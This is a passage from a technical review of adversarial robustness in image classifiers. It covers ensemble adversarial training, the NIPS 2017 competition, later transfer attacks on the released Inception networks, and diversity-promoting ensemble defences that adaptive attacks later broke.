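| Inception v3, one-step adversarial | None | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
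| Inception v3, three sources | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers) | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, four sources | The same two and Inception ResNet v2 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial | None | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, three sources | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

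With three sources, the worst transfer error fell from 40.8% to 34.0% for Inception v3 and from 34.5% to 27.0% for Inception ResNet v2. The clean error rose by 1.6 and 0.4 points, respectively. For Inception ResNet v2, the worst transfer attack added 6.8 points to the clean error, down from 14.7 points after one-step adversarial training.

The loss of clean accuracy may be larger than the table suggests. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) measured 73.5% clean accuracy for an ensemble-trained Inception v3, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary network. Their benchmark used only 1,000 ImageNet images, so some of the extra loss could be due to chance.

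FGSM was the strongest of the transfer attacks. Iterative attacks transferred less well, and so did attacks with a random first step, although the random step makes white-box attacks stronger. For example, perturbations from Inception v4 caused a 36.3% error rate in the one-step adversarially trained Inception v3, but 31.4% when the attack began with a random step. Attacks that combined the three held-out networks were no stronger than attacks that used one at a time. The conclusion about robustness therefore depends on the strength of the transfer attacks of 2017, and later attacks transferred better.

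White-box attacks with more than one step still succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues reported that error rates under iterative and random-step attacks were about as high as those of the one-step adversarially trained Inception v3. Attackers who can query the network for confidence scores can also exploit this weakness by running the random-step attack on an estimated gradient.

Training on iterative attacks gave better protection in the white-box setting. In the 2019 benchmark, the most robust ImageNet model under white-box attack was a ResNet-152 with added denoising layers, trained on PGD examples. Its clean accuracy was 64.3%, about nine points below the ensemble-trained Inception v3.

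### Decoupling or diversity?

The fixed networks may have helped for two reasons. Their perturbations do not depend on the network being trained, so training cannot weaken them. The fixed networks also make the perturbations more diverse, because different networks have different gradients.

Adding a fourth source of adversarial examples when training Inception v3 lowered the worst transfer error by only 0.6 points, about the size of the sampling error for 10,000 test images. It raised the white-box one-step error from 30.0% to 43.3%, as the share of adversarial examples from the network itself fell from a third to a quarter. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that decoupling was the main benefit and that diversity could add a marginal improvement.

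But the comparison does not cleanly separate the two explanations. Adding the fourth source increased both diversity and the share of perturbations that training could not weaken, but it helped little. Moving from one-step training to three sources also changed both. Training a network with a single fixed source of its own architecture would have been a better test, because it adds decoupling but little diversity.

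Tramèr and colleagues ran that test on MNIST. They trained four architectures with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on the 0-to-1 scale, using the predicted label to avoid label leaking. Architectures A, B and C were convolutional, and D had four fully connected hidden layers. For each, they trained one network with a single fixed source of the same architecture and another with three fixed sources of different architectures. The table gives the highest error rate across 12 transfer attacks, followed by the average.

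| Architecture | One-step adversarial | One fixed source | Three fixed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8% / 7.7% | 6.6% / 5.2% | 6.5% / 4.3% |
| B | 8.9% / 5.5% | 6.8% / 5.3% | 8.8% / 5.1% |
| C | 29.3% / 18.7% | 17.2% / 10.7% | 14.5% / 8.4% |
| D | 32.5% / 23.5% | 38.6% / 28.0% | 29.8% / 15.6% |

For architectures A and C, one fixed source provided most of the improvement, which supports the decoupling explanation. These architectures also had the most severe gradient masking. After one-step adversarial training, FGSM reached about 0% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on them, down from 17% and 25%.

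Architecture B had less to gain because it already dropped a random fifth of the input pixels during training, which varied the perturbations and limited the masking. Adding the same dropout to the other architectures helped only marginally. Earlier research had found that it significantly reduced accuracy on ImageNet, so it was not an attractive option there either.

Architecture D is the exception. One fixed source raised its worst transfer error from 32.5% to 38.6%, while three lowered it to 29.8%. D was close to linear, and even after one-step adversarial training FGSM reached 16% of the iterative attack's loss, the highest figure of the four, so decoupling had less masking to remove. The improvement with three sources more likely came from diversity, because they added perturbations from convolutional networks, while another copy of D probably produced perturbations much like D's own.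 Diversity does not explain why a single fixed source made D worse. That result could partly be variation between training runs, since only one network was trained per setting.

MNIST is also unusually easy to defend against L-infinity attacks. More than 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A perturbation of up to 0.3 therefore changes few pixels once the image is rounded to black and white. A network with rounded inputs and no adversarial training had an error rate of at most 11.4% under a white-box iterative attack.

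### A bound on future transfer attacks

Tramèr and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect protection against sources not used in training. They treated the problem as domain adaptation, in which a model learns from data drawn from certain distributions and is then used on data from another. Each fixed network $i$ produces adversarial examples with distribution $\mathcal{A}_i$, and a future attacker produces examples with distribution $\mathcal{A}^*$.

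Let $\hat{R}(h)$ be the average loss of a model $h$ on $N$ training examples, drawn equally from $k$ fixed sources, and let $R^*(h)$ be its expected loss on the future attack. With probability at least $1-\tau$, every model in the class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\big|\hat{R}(h) - R^*(h)\big| \le \mathrm{disc} + 2\,\mathcal{R}_N + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{N}}\right)$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathcal{R}_N$ measures how easily models in the class can fit random noise. It and the last term shrink towards zero as the number of examples grows. The discrepancy term does not:

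$$\mathrm{disc} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\; \sup_{h_1, h_2 \in \mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_{\mathcal{A}_i}[h_1(x)=h_2(x)] - \Pr_{\mathcal{A}^*}[h_1(x)=h_2(x)]\Big|$$

The final term averages a discrepancy over the training sources. The discrepancy for a source is the largest difference, over all pairs of models, between how often the two models agree on examples from that source and how often they agree on examples from the future attack. If two models agree on 95% of the examples from a single training source but on only 70% of those from the future attack, the discrepancy is at least 0.25. The bound then allows the error rate on the future attack to be 25 percentage points higher than in training.

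So the bound guarantees a low error only if the model did well on the training attacks and the future attack resembles them in this sense. A white-box attack may not resemble them, because the attacker fits it to the finished network. The formal version also simplifies the method by leaving out clean examples and perturbations generated from the network being trained.

The bound is also weak for model classes as flexible as deep networks. If a class contains models that can tell the two kinds of perturbation apart, it can also contain two models that agree on one kind and disagree on the other. The discrepancy is then close to 1, and the bound allows almost any error rate. The argument for the degenerate minimum assumed a highly flexible class, so the bound is least informative where that argument applies. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that stronger guarantees seemed out of reach on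 ImageNet and relied on experiments instead.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

A 2017 competition at the machine-learning conference NIPS, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), tested the method independently. Teams submitted programs that attacked or classified ImageNet-like images, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Attacks could not query the defences and could change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

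The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 defences in the first development round, with 95.3% accuracy against the runner-up's 89.9%. The organisers had deliberately chosen easy images, on which the network had a clean accuracy of 97.9%, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 points on average. These were also early attacks, and submissions kept improving in later rounds.

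Tramèr and colleagues then released the network publicly, so attackers could compute perturbations on it directly. In the final round, it served as a baseline, scored 77.3% and placed 56th of 107. Its accuracy against the most damaging attack was 1.9%. The winning attack combined the gradients of eight networks, including this one and both ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3. The fall in the network's score therefore reflects both white-box access and better transfer attacks.

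Many of the final defences used the released network as a component. The second-placed team, which scored 92.4%, randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to the network. Another team first perturbed the images at random. Its accuracy was at least 53.6% against every attack, which was the best worst-case result in the competition.

Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that defences with ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case, and contrasted them with the winning defence, whose accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. But *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) lists two networks trained with this method among the four that the winning defence used. The baseline's 1.9% also suggests that the randomisation accounted for much of the better worst-case result.

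### Does it smooth the decision boundary?

Descriptions of ensemble adversarial training often say that it smooths or softens the decision boundary. This can mean a smoother loss around each image, a boundary farther from the data, or less confident outputs. A network can have one of these properties without the others.

Consider a model that gives the correct class a probability of $\sigma(kd)$, where $d$ is the distance from the image to the boundary and $k$ controls the steepness. At $d = 2$, lowering $k$ from 3 to 1 reduces the probability from 99.8% to 88%, but an attack still has to move the image by 2 to change the prediction. Moving the boundary to $d = 3$ with $k = 1$ makes the model harder to fool and raises the probability to 95%. A smooth loss does not imply safety either. In the one-pixel example, the undefended network's loss had no kink, but darkening the pixel by 8 raised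 the loss to 4.20.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the loss, not the distance to the boundary or the confidence of the outputs. On average, the one-step attack reached these shares of the iterative attack's loss:

| Training | Inception v3 | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% | 17% |
| One-step adversarial | 7% | 8% |
| Three sources | 13% | 14% |
| Four sources | 18% | |

Ensemble adversarial training reversed much of the damage that one-step training had done to the gradient. With four sources, the ratio almost returned to that of an ordinary network. The two-step attack also became stronger than the random-step attack again, so the gradient at the clean image was again a better attack direction than a random one. But no ratio rose above that of the ordinary network, so these measurements do not show that the loss became smoother than the ordinary network's.

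A further experiment counted how many mutually orthogonal perturbations fooled each network. Every perturbation had to change each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ and align partly with the gradient. For four orthogonal perturbations, Tramèr and colleagues could use sign patterns such as

$$(+,+,+,-),\quad (+,+,-,+),\quad (+,-,+,+),\quad (-,+,+,+)$$

Each pattern, repeated across the image, matches the gradient's sign at three of every four pixels and opposes it at the fourth. If the gradient has the same magnitude at every pixel, each perturbation raises the loss half as much as FGSM does in a linear approximation. In general, $k$ orthogonal perturbations can each achieve $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the full increase, and Tramèr and colleagues proved that this is the best possible alignment with the gradient's signs.

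When the loss is nearly linear, the count indirectly measures distance to the decision boundary. If an FGSM step of 2 is just enough to change a prediction, a budget of 10 allows up to 25 orthogonal adversarial directions, because $10/\sqrt{25} = 2$. If the gradient is misleading, however, a count of zero may only mean that the search tried the wrong directions.

The search covered 500 correctly classified images and stopped at 100 adversarial directions per image. For the ordinary Inception v3, it found more than 50 directions for 30% of images. For the one-step adversarially trained network at $\varepsilon \ge 10$, it found none for about 80% of images and at least 90 for most of the rest, which is consistent with gradient masking. For the ensemble-trained network with three sources, it found many directions for only a small fraction of images. This suggests greater robustness along the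 gradient, but some masking remained, and iterative attacks still found damaging perturbations.

Researchers have directly measured decision boundaries for other forms of adversarial training. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, an earlier 2017 paper, reports that the average gap between two networks' boundaries along an adversarial direction grew from 0.32 to 0.63 when one network was adversarially trained. The undefended network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, so a perturbation had to cover about 2.27 to cross both boundaries. The attack still transferred because its perturbations had length 5.

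*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the boundary moves closer to both training and test images during ordinary training, and that adversarial training greatly reduces this movement on simple tasks. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the boundary's distance and curvature separately on CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial training moved it further from test images and made it flatter. The training method affected both properties much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. None of these experiments used ensemble adversarial training, so they cannot show that it has the same effects.

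A flatter boundary can help an attacker. *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword* (2021) points out that attacks that use only the predicted label typically estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which is easier when the boundary is flatter. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) likewise separates the boundary's position from the smoothness of the surface around it, splitting the adversarial training loss approximately into a term that orients the boundary and a term that smooths the surface.

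In the competition report, Kurakin and colleagues claim more specifically that ordinary adversarial training tends to mask gradients instead of moving the decision boundary, and that training on perturbations from several models largely overcomes this. The transfer results support part of that claim. The held-out networks produce the same perturbed images whichever version of Inception v3 is under attack, so masking cannot explain the fall in the worst transfer error from 40.8% to 34.0%. The boundary must have moved so that more of those images fell on the correct side. However, the success of white-box iterative attacks shows that, for most images, the boundary was still within the perturbation budget in other directions.

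## How ensemble-trained models fare against later transfer attacks

The 2017 evidence for ensemble adversarial training came from tests against the transfer attacks known at the time. Tramèr and colleagues released their three networks, so other researchers could test stronger attacks on the same models. These networks are usually called Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4 (Inception v3 trained with three and four sources) and IncRes-v2ens (Inception ResNet v2 trained with three).

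The networks became standard targets partly because they were trained to resist transfer attacks, and partly because undefended versions of the same architectures were available for comparison. The 2017 competition also left a set of 1,000 images that researchers still use. Some of the competition's other defences contained the released networks, so the same network often appears more than once in a test. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, attacked seven defences. Three were the released networks, and a fourth was a competition team's defence that added random resizing and padding in front of IncRes-v2ens.

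### Why iterative attacks began to transfer

In the 2017 tests, FGSM transferred better than any iterative attack, and it still transfers better than the plain iterative method. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared about a hundred attacks with a budget of 16/255, mostly using ResNet-50 as the source. FGSM made an undefended Inception v3 misclassify 32.8% of images, compared with 17.7% for the plain iterative method. The iterative method fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, but its perturbations were fitted too closely to that model to transfer well.

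Three changes reduced this overfitting. Momentum combines each new gradient with those from earlier steps, which steadies the direction of the search. Input transformations average the gradients over altered copies of the image, so the perturbation depends less on how the source network responds to any single copy. Attacking several source networks at once favours perturbations that fool all of them.

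In the 2026 benchmark, adding momentum to the attack raised the error rate on Inception v3 from 17.7% to 37.4%, and adding random resizing and padding raised it to 57.1%. Using four source networks instead of one raised the momentum attack's success rate against Swin, a vision transformer not among the sources, from 28.1% to 65.3%.

### Success rates on the released networks

The table gives the share of images that each attack made the released networks misclassify. Each attack used 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The results for PGN and AFA come from *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The others come from Guo and colleagues, who reran the older attacks.

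| Attack | Year | Source | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM (resizing and padding) | 2019 | Inception v3 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 9.4% |
| SIM (scaled copies) | 2019 | Inception v3 | 32.6% | 31.1% | 17.6% |
| Admix (blending in other images) | 2021 | Inception v3 | 40.1% | 39.0% | 21.1% |
| SSA (changes to image frequencies) | 2022 | Inception v3 | 40.6% | 38.2% | 23.3% |
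| PGN (seeking flat regions of the loss) | 2023 | Inception v3 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 46.2% |
| Multi-scale copies | July 2025 | Inception v3 | 42.2% | 42.6% | 27.2% |
| Multi-scale copies and three older transformations | July 2025 | Inception v3 and v4 | 89.5% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| AFA (a refinement of the flat-region idea) | November 2025 | Inception v3 | 73.0% | 73.2% | 50.9% |

Zhang and colleagues counted every misclassified image, including any that the network would have got wrong without an attack. That should add little, because they used the competition's deliberately easy images. Guo and colleagues do not specify whether they counted only correctly classified images. (One column in Zhang and colleagues' results carries the label of an ensemble-trained Inception v4, but a figure caption suggests that it is Inc-v3ens4.)

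The worst transfer attacks of 2017 raised the three networks' error rates by 10.4, 9.2 and 6.8 percentage points above their clean error rates. Assuming the networks still misclassified every image they had got wrong without an attack, those attacks succeeded on about 14%, 12% and 9% of the images that the networks had classified correctly. The two-source attack of July 2025 succeeded on 82% to 90%. Combining the multi-scale copies with a 2024 method that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image was even more effective, with success rates of 92.5%, 92.2% and 83.5%.

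Momentum alone was not enough to break the networks. A 2024 attack that only improves how the momentum is initialised reached 22.2%, 20.8% and 9.8% with Inception v3 as the source. The two-source attack in the table did break them, and it needed no new technique from 2025. Without the multi-scale copies, it still reached 80.0%, 78.5% and 69.3% using three transformations that all date from 2019.

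Some of the improvement in transfer attacks over the years reflects more computation. Each attack step takes one gradient in DIM, seven with multi-scale copies and 80 in AFA. Wang and colleagues also found that several recent attacks did no better than older ones under the same conditions, and attributed the published gains partly to unfair comparisons.

### What remains of the advantage

Tramèr and colleagues had claimed that ensemble adversarial training resists transfer better than one-step adversarial training does. Zhang and colleagues also attacked another adversarially trained Inception v3, apparently the one-step version. With Inception v3 as the source, the ensemble-trained networks had a clear advantage against the weaker 2024 momentum attack, which fooled them on 22.2% and 20.8% of images, compared with 30.6% for the one-step network. The advantage almost disappeared against the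 stronger AFA, which fooled them on 73.0% and 73.2%, compared with 75.7%. With Inception v4 as the source, AFA was slightly less successful against the one-step network (73.2%) than against the ensemble-trained ones (75.1% and 75.3%).

Ensemble adversarial training still offered some protection. With Inception v4 as the source model, AFA fooled an undefended Inception ResNet v2 on 93.7% of images and the ensemble-trained version on 57.1%.

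### An adversarially trained target in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested a network adversarially trained with the fast single-step method of Wong and colleagues, rather than the three released networks. They also tested HGD, the denoiser that won the 2017 competition. Two of the four networks behind it were ensemble-trained. The success rates below count every misclassified image.

| Attack | Adversarially trained network | HGD |
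|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative method | 39.7% | 5.9% |
| Momentum | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| Momentum, four source networks | 43.4% | 63.0% |
| Block shuffling and rotation, 2024 | 44.8% | 84.7% |
| OPS, 2025 | 60.9% | 98.1% |
| DRA, 2022 | 70.8% | 93.2% |

The adversarially trained network probably makes many of these mistakes without any attack, since even the least successful untargeted attack in the benchmark scored 38.4%. If that is close to the network's clean error rate, the best attack fooled it on about half of the images it normally gets right, and most attacks fooled it on very few. HGD has a much lower error rate under weak attacks but almost no resistance to the best ones.

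The contrast is even sharper when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. An attack that learns which transformations to use produced the chosen class for 86.8% of images on HGD and 0.2% on the adversarially trained network. OPS reached 45.2% on that network, and no other attack exceeded 0.3%.

Most of these attacks used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source model. DRA, the most successful against the adversarially trained network, first fine-tunes its source model, so the choice of source model may matter as much as the search procedure.

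### Adversarially trained networks as sources

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compares ordinary pretrained and adversarially trained versions of 36 ImageNet architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The adversarially trained versions were produced with free adversarial training, which repeats each batch several times and uses every backward pass to update both the perturbations and the weights. The perturbation budget during training was 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

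To measure transfer, they used both versions of four small architectures as sources and both versions of eight larger ones as targets. They attacked 2,000 images with a momentum-based method at $\varepsilon = 16$. The table gives the targets' average accuracy over all images, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. The clean averages come from the accuracies they list for each target.

| Source of the perturbations | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
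|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Against adversarially trained targets, attacks crafted on ordinary source models lowered accuracy by 16 points, while those crafted on adversarially trained sources lowered it by 51. Against ordinary targets, the two kinds of source differed by only about 6 points, and an ordinary source could do slightly better if it closely resembled the target. For example, attacks from the ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the ordinary DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.5%, while attacks from the adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%.

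The attack budget was eight times the training budget, so the low accuracy of 13.2% is not surprising. The targets had already dropped to about 6% to 13% under white-box PGD at $\varepsilon = 5$. The difference between sources is more important, because they all had the same budget. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on similar, object-like features, so a perturbation that damages those features in one network damages them in others. Their visual comparison of which pixels influenced a few networks fits this explanation but doesn't test it.

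In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues saw the opposite with their one-step adversarially trained Inception v3, though gradient masking may explain that result. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results from the same year agree with the newer finding. Their robust network was far more vulnerable to perturbations from another robust network than to those from an ordinary one.

Awad and colleagues did not test ensemble-trained networks as sources or targets. But the original ImageNet training used only ordinary networks as its fixed networks, so these could not supply the kind of perturbation that transferred best to robust networks in Awad and colleagues' experiments.

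### Resistance to transfer without robustness

A network can resist transfer attacks simply because its gradients differ from those of the attacker's source network. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), Zimmer and Karame produced this effect without training on adversarial examples, by changing ordinary training settings such as the learning rate. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 test images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They ran a transfer attack using ten source networks of various architectures, and a query attack using Square Attack with 500 queries.

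| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer | Accuracy under queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Settings tuned for both attacks | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Lowering the learning rate made the network harder to attack by transfer but easier to attack with queries. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to a less smooth loss, which curves more sharply around each image when the learning rate is low. The gradients of this loss align less with those of the source networks, so transferred perturbations work less well, but a smaller perturbation can be enough for an attacker who queries the network directly. Their measurements of curvature and gradient similarity support this explanation.

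The source networks all used default training settings, but Tramèr and colleagues had assumed an attacker who knows the target's training procedure. Such an attacker could train the source networks with the same low learning rate. The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet, where lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20% but cut clean accuracy from 69% to 47%. Adversarial training remained much stronger against both attacks on CIFAR-10, although it could take up to 40 GPU hours per model. Averaging the outputs of several networks trained on separate parts of the data narrowed the gap.

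### Where the bound stops applying

Tramèr and colleagues' theoretical bound gives a guarantee against a future attack only if that attack's adversarial examples resemble those used in training. This resemblance depends on both the attack procedure and the source network. The released networks were trained on one-step perturbations, while the later attacks take ten steps and average gradients over transformed images.

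Guo and colleagues' results partly separate these two factors. Inc-v3ens4, unlike Inc-v3ens3, was trained on perturbations from Inception ResNet v2. Across six attacks that used Inception ResNet v2 as the source, Inc-v3ens4's error rate averaged 5.8 points lower than Inc-v3ens3's. With the three other sources, it was still 1.2 to 4.1 points lower, so training on one-step perturbations from a network added at most a few points of protection against iterative attacks from that network.

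IncRes-v2ens had also trained on perturbations from Inception ResNet v2 but not from Inception v4. The multi-scale attack still fooled it on 56.0% of images when Inception ResNet v2 was the source and on 37.3% when Inception v4 was. These results do not contradict the bound, because its discrepancy term can be large when the attack is new, even if the source network was used in training. But they suggest that resistance to one-step perturbations from a few networks does not extend to transfer attacks in general.

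## Training several models to resist attacks together

Unlike ensemble adversarial training, a co-trained ensemble keeps all its members in use, and its prediction is usually the average of their output distributions. For $M$ members, the average is

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}(x)$$

The hope is that a perturbation that fools one member will leave the others right, so the average will still favour the true class.

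### What averaging does near a boundary

Suppose a single number $x$ describes an image, and three models assign probabilities of $\sigma(4(x+1))$, $\sigma(4x)$ and $\sigma(4(x-1))$ to the true class. Their decision boundaries are at $x = -1$, $0$ and $1$.

| Position x | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
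| 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Between 0.5 and −0.5, model B's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12, while the average falls from 0.67 to 0.33, less than half as much. But the average's boundary is still at 0, so the ensemble is no harder to fool than model B.

Averaging also allows one confident wrong prediction to outweigh two less confident correct ones. With two classes, if two members give the true class 60% and the third gives it 10%, the average is 43%, so the ensemble predicts the wrong class.

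A white-box attacker can treat the averaged networks as one large network and compute its gradient. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) tested this on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Under 20-step PGD, an ensemble of two ordinary networks had 38% accuracy and a single network had 9%. After 500 steps, the ensemble had 2% and the single network 4%, so averaging had only slowed the attack.

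Averaging does not stop transfer attacks either. Zimmer and Karame averaged the logits of three, five or seven ordinary ResNet-18 networks, and accuracy under their transfer attack was 0%, the same as for one network. Accuracy under Square Attack with 500 queries rose from 26% for one network to between 37% and 40% for the ensembles.

### Making the members fail differently

Networks trained separately on the same data tend to share weaknesses, so researchers added terms to the training loss to make the members differ.

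Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, diversifies the probabilities of the wrong classes. If $L_m$ is the cross-entropy of member $m$, the loss is

$$\sum_{m} L_m \;-\; \alpha H(\bar p) \;-\; \beta \log\det(V^\top V)$$

Each column of $V$ holds one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 if these columns are orthogonal and 0 if two are identical. The entropy $H(\bar p)$ grows as the average prediction spreads over more classes. Without this term, the best solution puts all the probability on the true class, which leaves no wrong-class probabilities to diversify.

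For a photograph of a dog, three members might each give "dog" a probability of 0.7. The first gives 0.1 each to car, frog and ship, the second to plane, truck and cat, and the third to bird, deer and horse. The determinant is then 1, and their average prediction gives each wrong class 0.033. Because the members agree on the right answer but spread the remaining probability over different wrong classes, it should be harder for an attack to push them all to the same wrong class.

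Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, instead compared the members' input gradients, $g_m = \nabla_x L_m$. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) penalises pairs that point the same way:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m L_m + \lambda \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(g_a, g_b)\big)$$

For three members, the penalty term is 2.10 when all the gradients are identical and reaches its minimum of 0.60 when they lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If the gradients in that arrangement also have equal length, they sum to zero, so an attack on the average loss has no gradient to follow at the clean image, even if damaging perturbations exist nearby.

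Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ on the 0-to-1 scale, GAL raised the accuracy of five ResNet-20 networks under a momentum attack from 10.2% to 50.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. Under the same attack, training the members on perturbations from a fixed network gave 66.5%, and combining the two methods gave 74.1%.

DVERGE trains each member on the weaknesses of the others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, start with two images, $x$ and $x_s$, and alter $x_s$ within a budget until member $j$'s internal features resemble those of $x$:

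$$z_j = \arg\min_{z} \|h_j(z) - h_j(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $h_j$ is the output of a randomly chosen layer. If $x_s$ shows a cat and $x$ a dog, $z_j$ still looks like a cat to a person, but member $j$ sees a dog. Every other member $i$ then trains to call it a cat, with the loss

$$\sum_{j \ne i} L_i(z_j, y_s)$$

where $y_s$ is the label of $x_s$. The members take turns, so the sources of these images keep changing, unlike the fixed networks in ensemble adversarial training. A member can lower this loss by relying on different fragile features from the others, without becoming robust itself.

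The method greatly reduced transfer between members. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$, 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one of three members fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. With GAL, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members. Yet Yang and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy under white-box attack remained low. An attacker who has the whole ensemble can look for a perturbation that fools all the members at once, so examples don't need to transfer from one member to another.

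### Why misaligned gradients are not enough

If two linear models have gradients of the same length with cosine similarity $s$, the best common direction for an L2 attack lies halfway between the gradients. This attack raises each model's loss by $\sqrt{(1+s)/2}$ times as much as an attack on that model alone could. For orthogonal gradients this factor is 71%, so the defence removes less than a third of the attack's effect. The gradients of nonlinear models can also become aligned a short distance from the clean image.

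*TRS* (2021), short for Transferability Reduced Smooth ensemble, gives an upper bound on transfer that contains the same square root. The bound also grows with the size of the gradients and with how quickly they change. The method therefore penalises both alignment and large gradients, for every pair of members:

$$\lambda_1 \big|\cos(g_a, g_b)\big| + \lambda_2 \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le r} \Big(\|\nabla L_a(\hat x)\|_2 + \|\nabla L_b(\hat x)\|_2\Big)$$

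The absolute value makes the goal orthogonal gradients rather than opposite ones. The maximum, which PGD approximates, is taken over the image and the region around it.

*TRS* also retested the earlier methods with 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Budgets are on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Ensemble | Accuracy at ε = 0.01 | Accuracy at ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
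| TRS, cosine term only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS, cosine term and gradient size at the image only | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS, complete | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The cosine term alone gave no protection against PGD, although the same ensemble reached 56.1% accuracy under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.02$. That pattern is typical of gradient masking. Most of the benefit came from limiting the gradients throughout the region. But even the complete method had only 15.1% accuracy at about two thirds of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

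Zimmer and Karame found that less smooth networks resist transferred attacks better. This doesn't necessarily contradict *TRS*, because they changed only the target, whereas *TRS* smooths every member of the ensemble. The resistance probably came from lower gradient similarity, since their own version of the bound on transfer grows as the target becomes less smooth.

### How the claims for ADP collapsed

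Pang and colleagues had reported 48.4% accuracy for ADP under PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the released model again and reduced its accuracy to zero:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
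| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts | 7% |
| Adding an attack that moves along the decision boundary | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

The original attack took ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, so it could move each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. A pixel that started at one edge of the allowed range could not reach the other edge, $2\varepsilon$ away. This may be why PGD did less damage than the basic iterative method, which had made Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues suspicious. The original evaluation used many attacks, but several were close variants of one another and failed for the same reason.

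Two more ensemble defences failed. One assigned each member a different yes-or-no task and combined the answers as in an error-correcting code. Its accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ fell from a reported 57% to under 5% when the attack bypassed numerically unstable operations in the output. The other took a majority vote among networks of different numerical precision. Running 100 steps of PGD on the networks' average probabilities reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5%.

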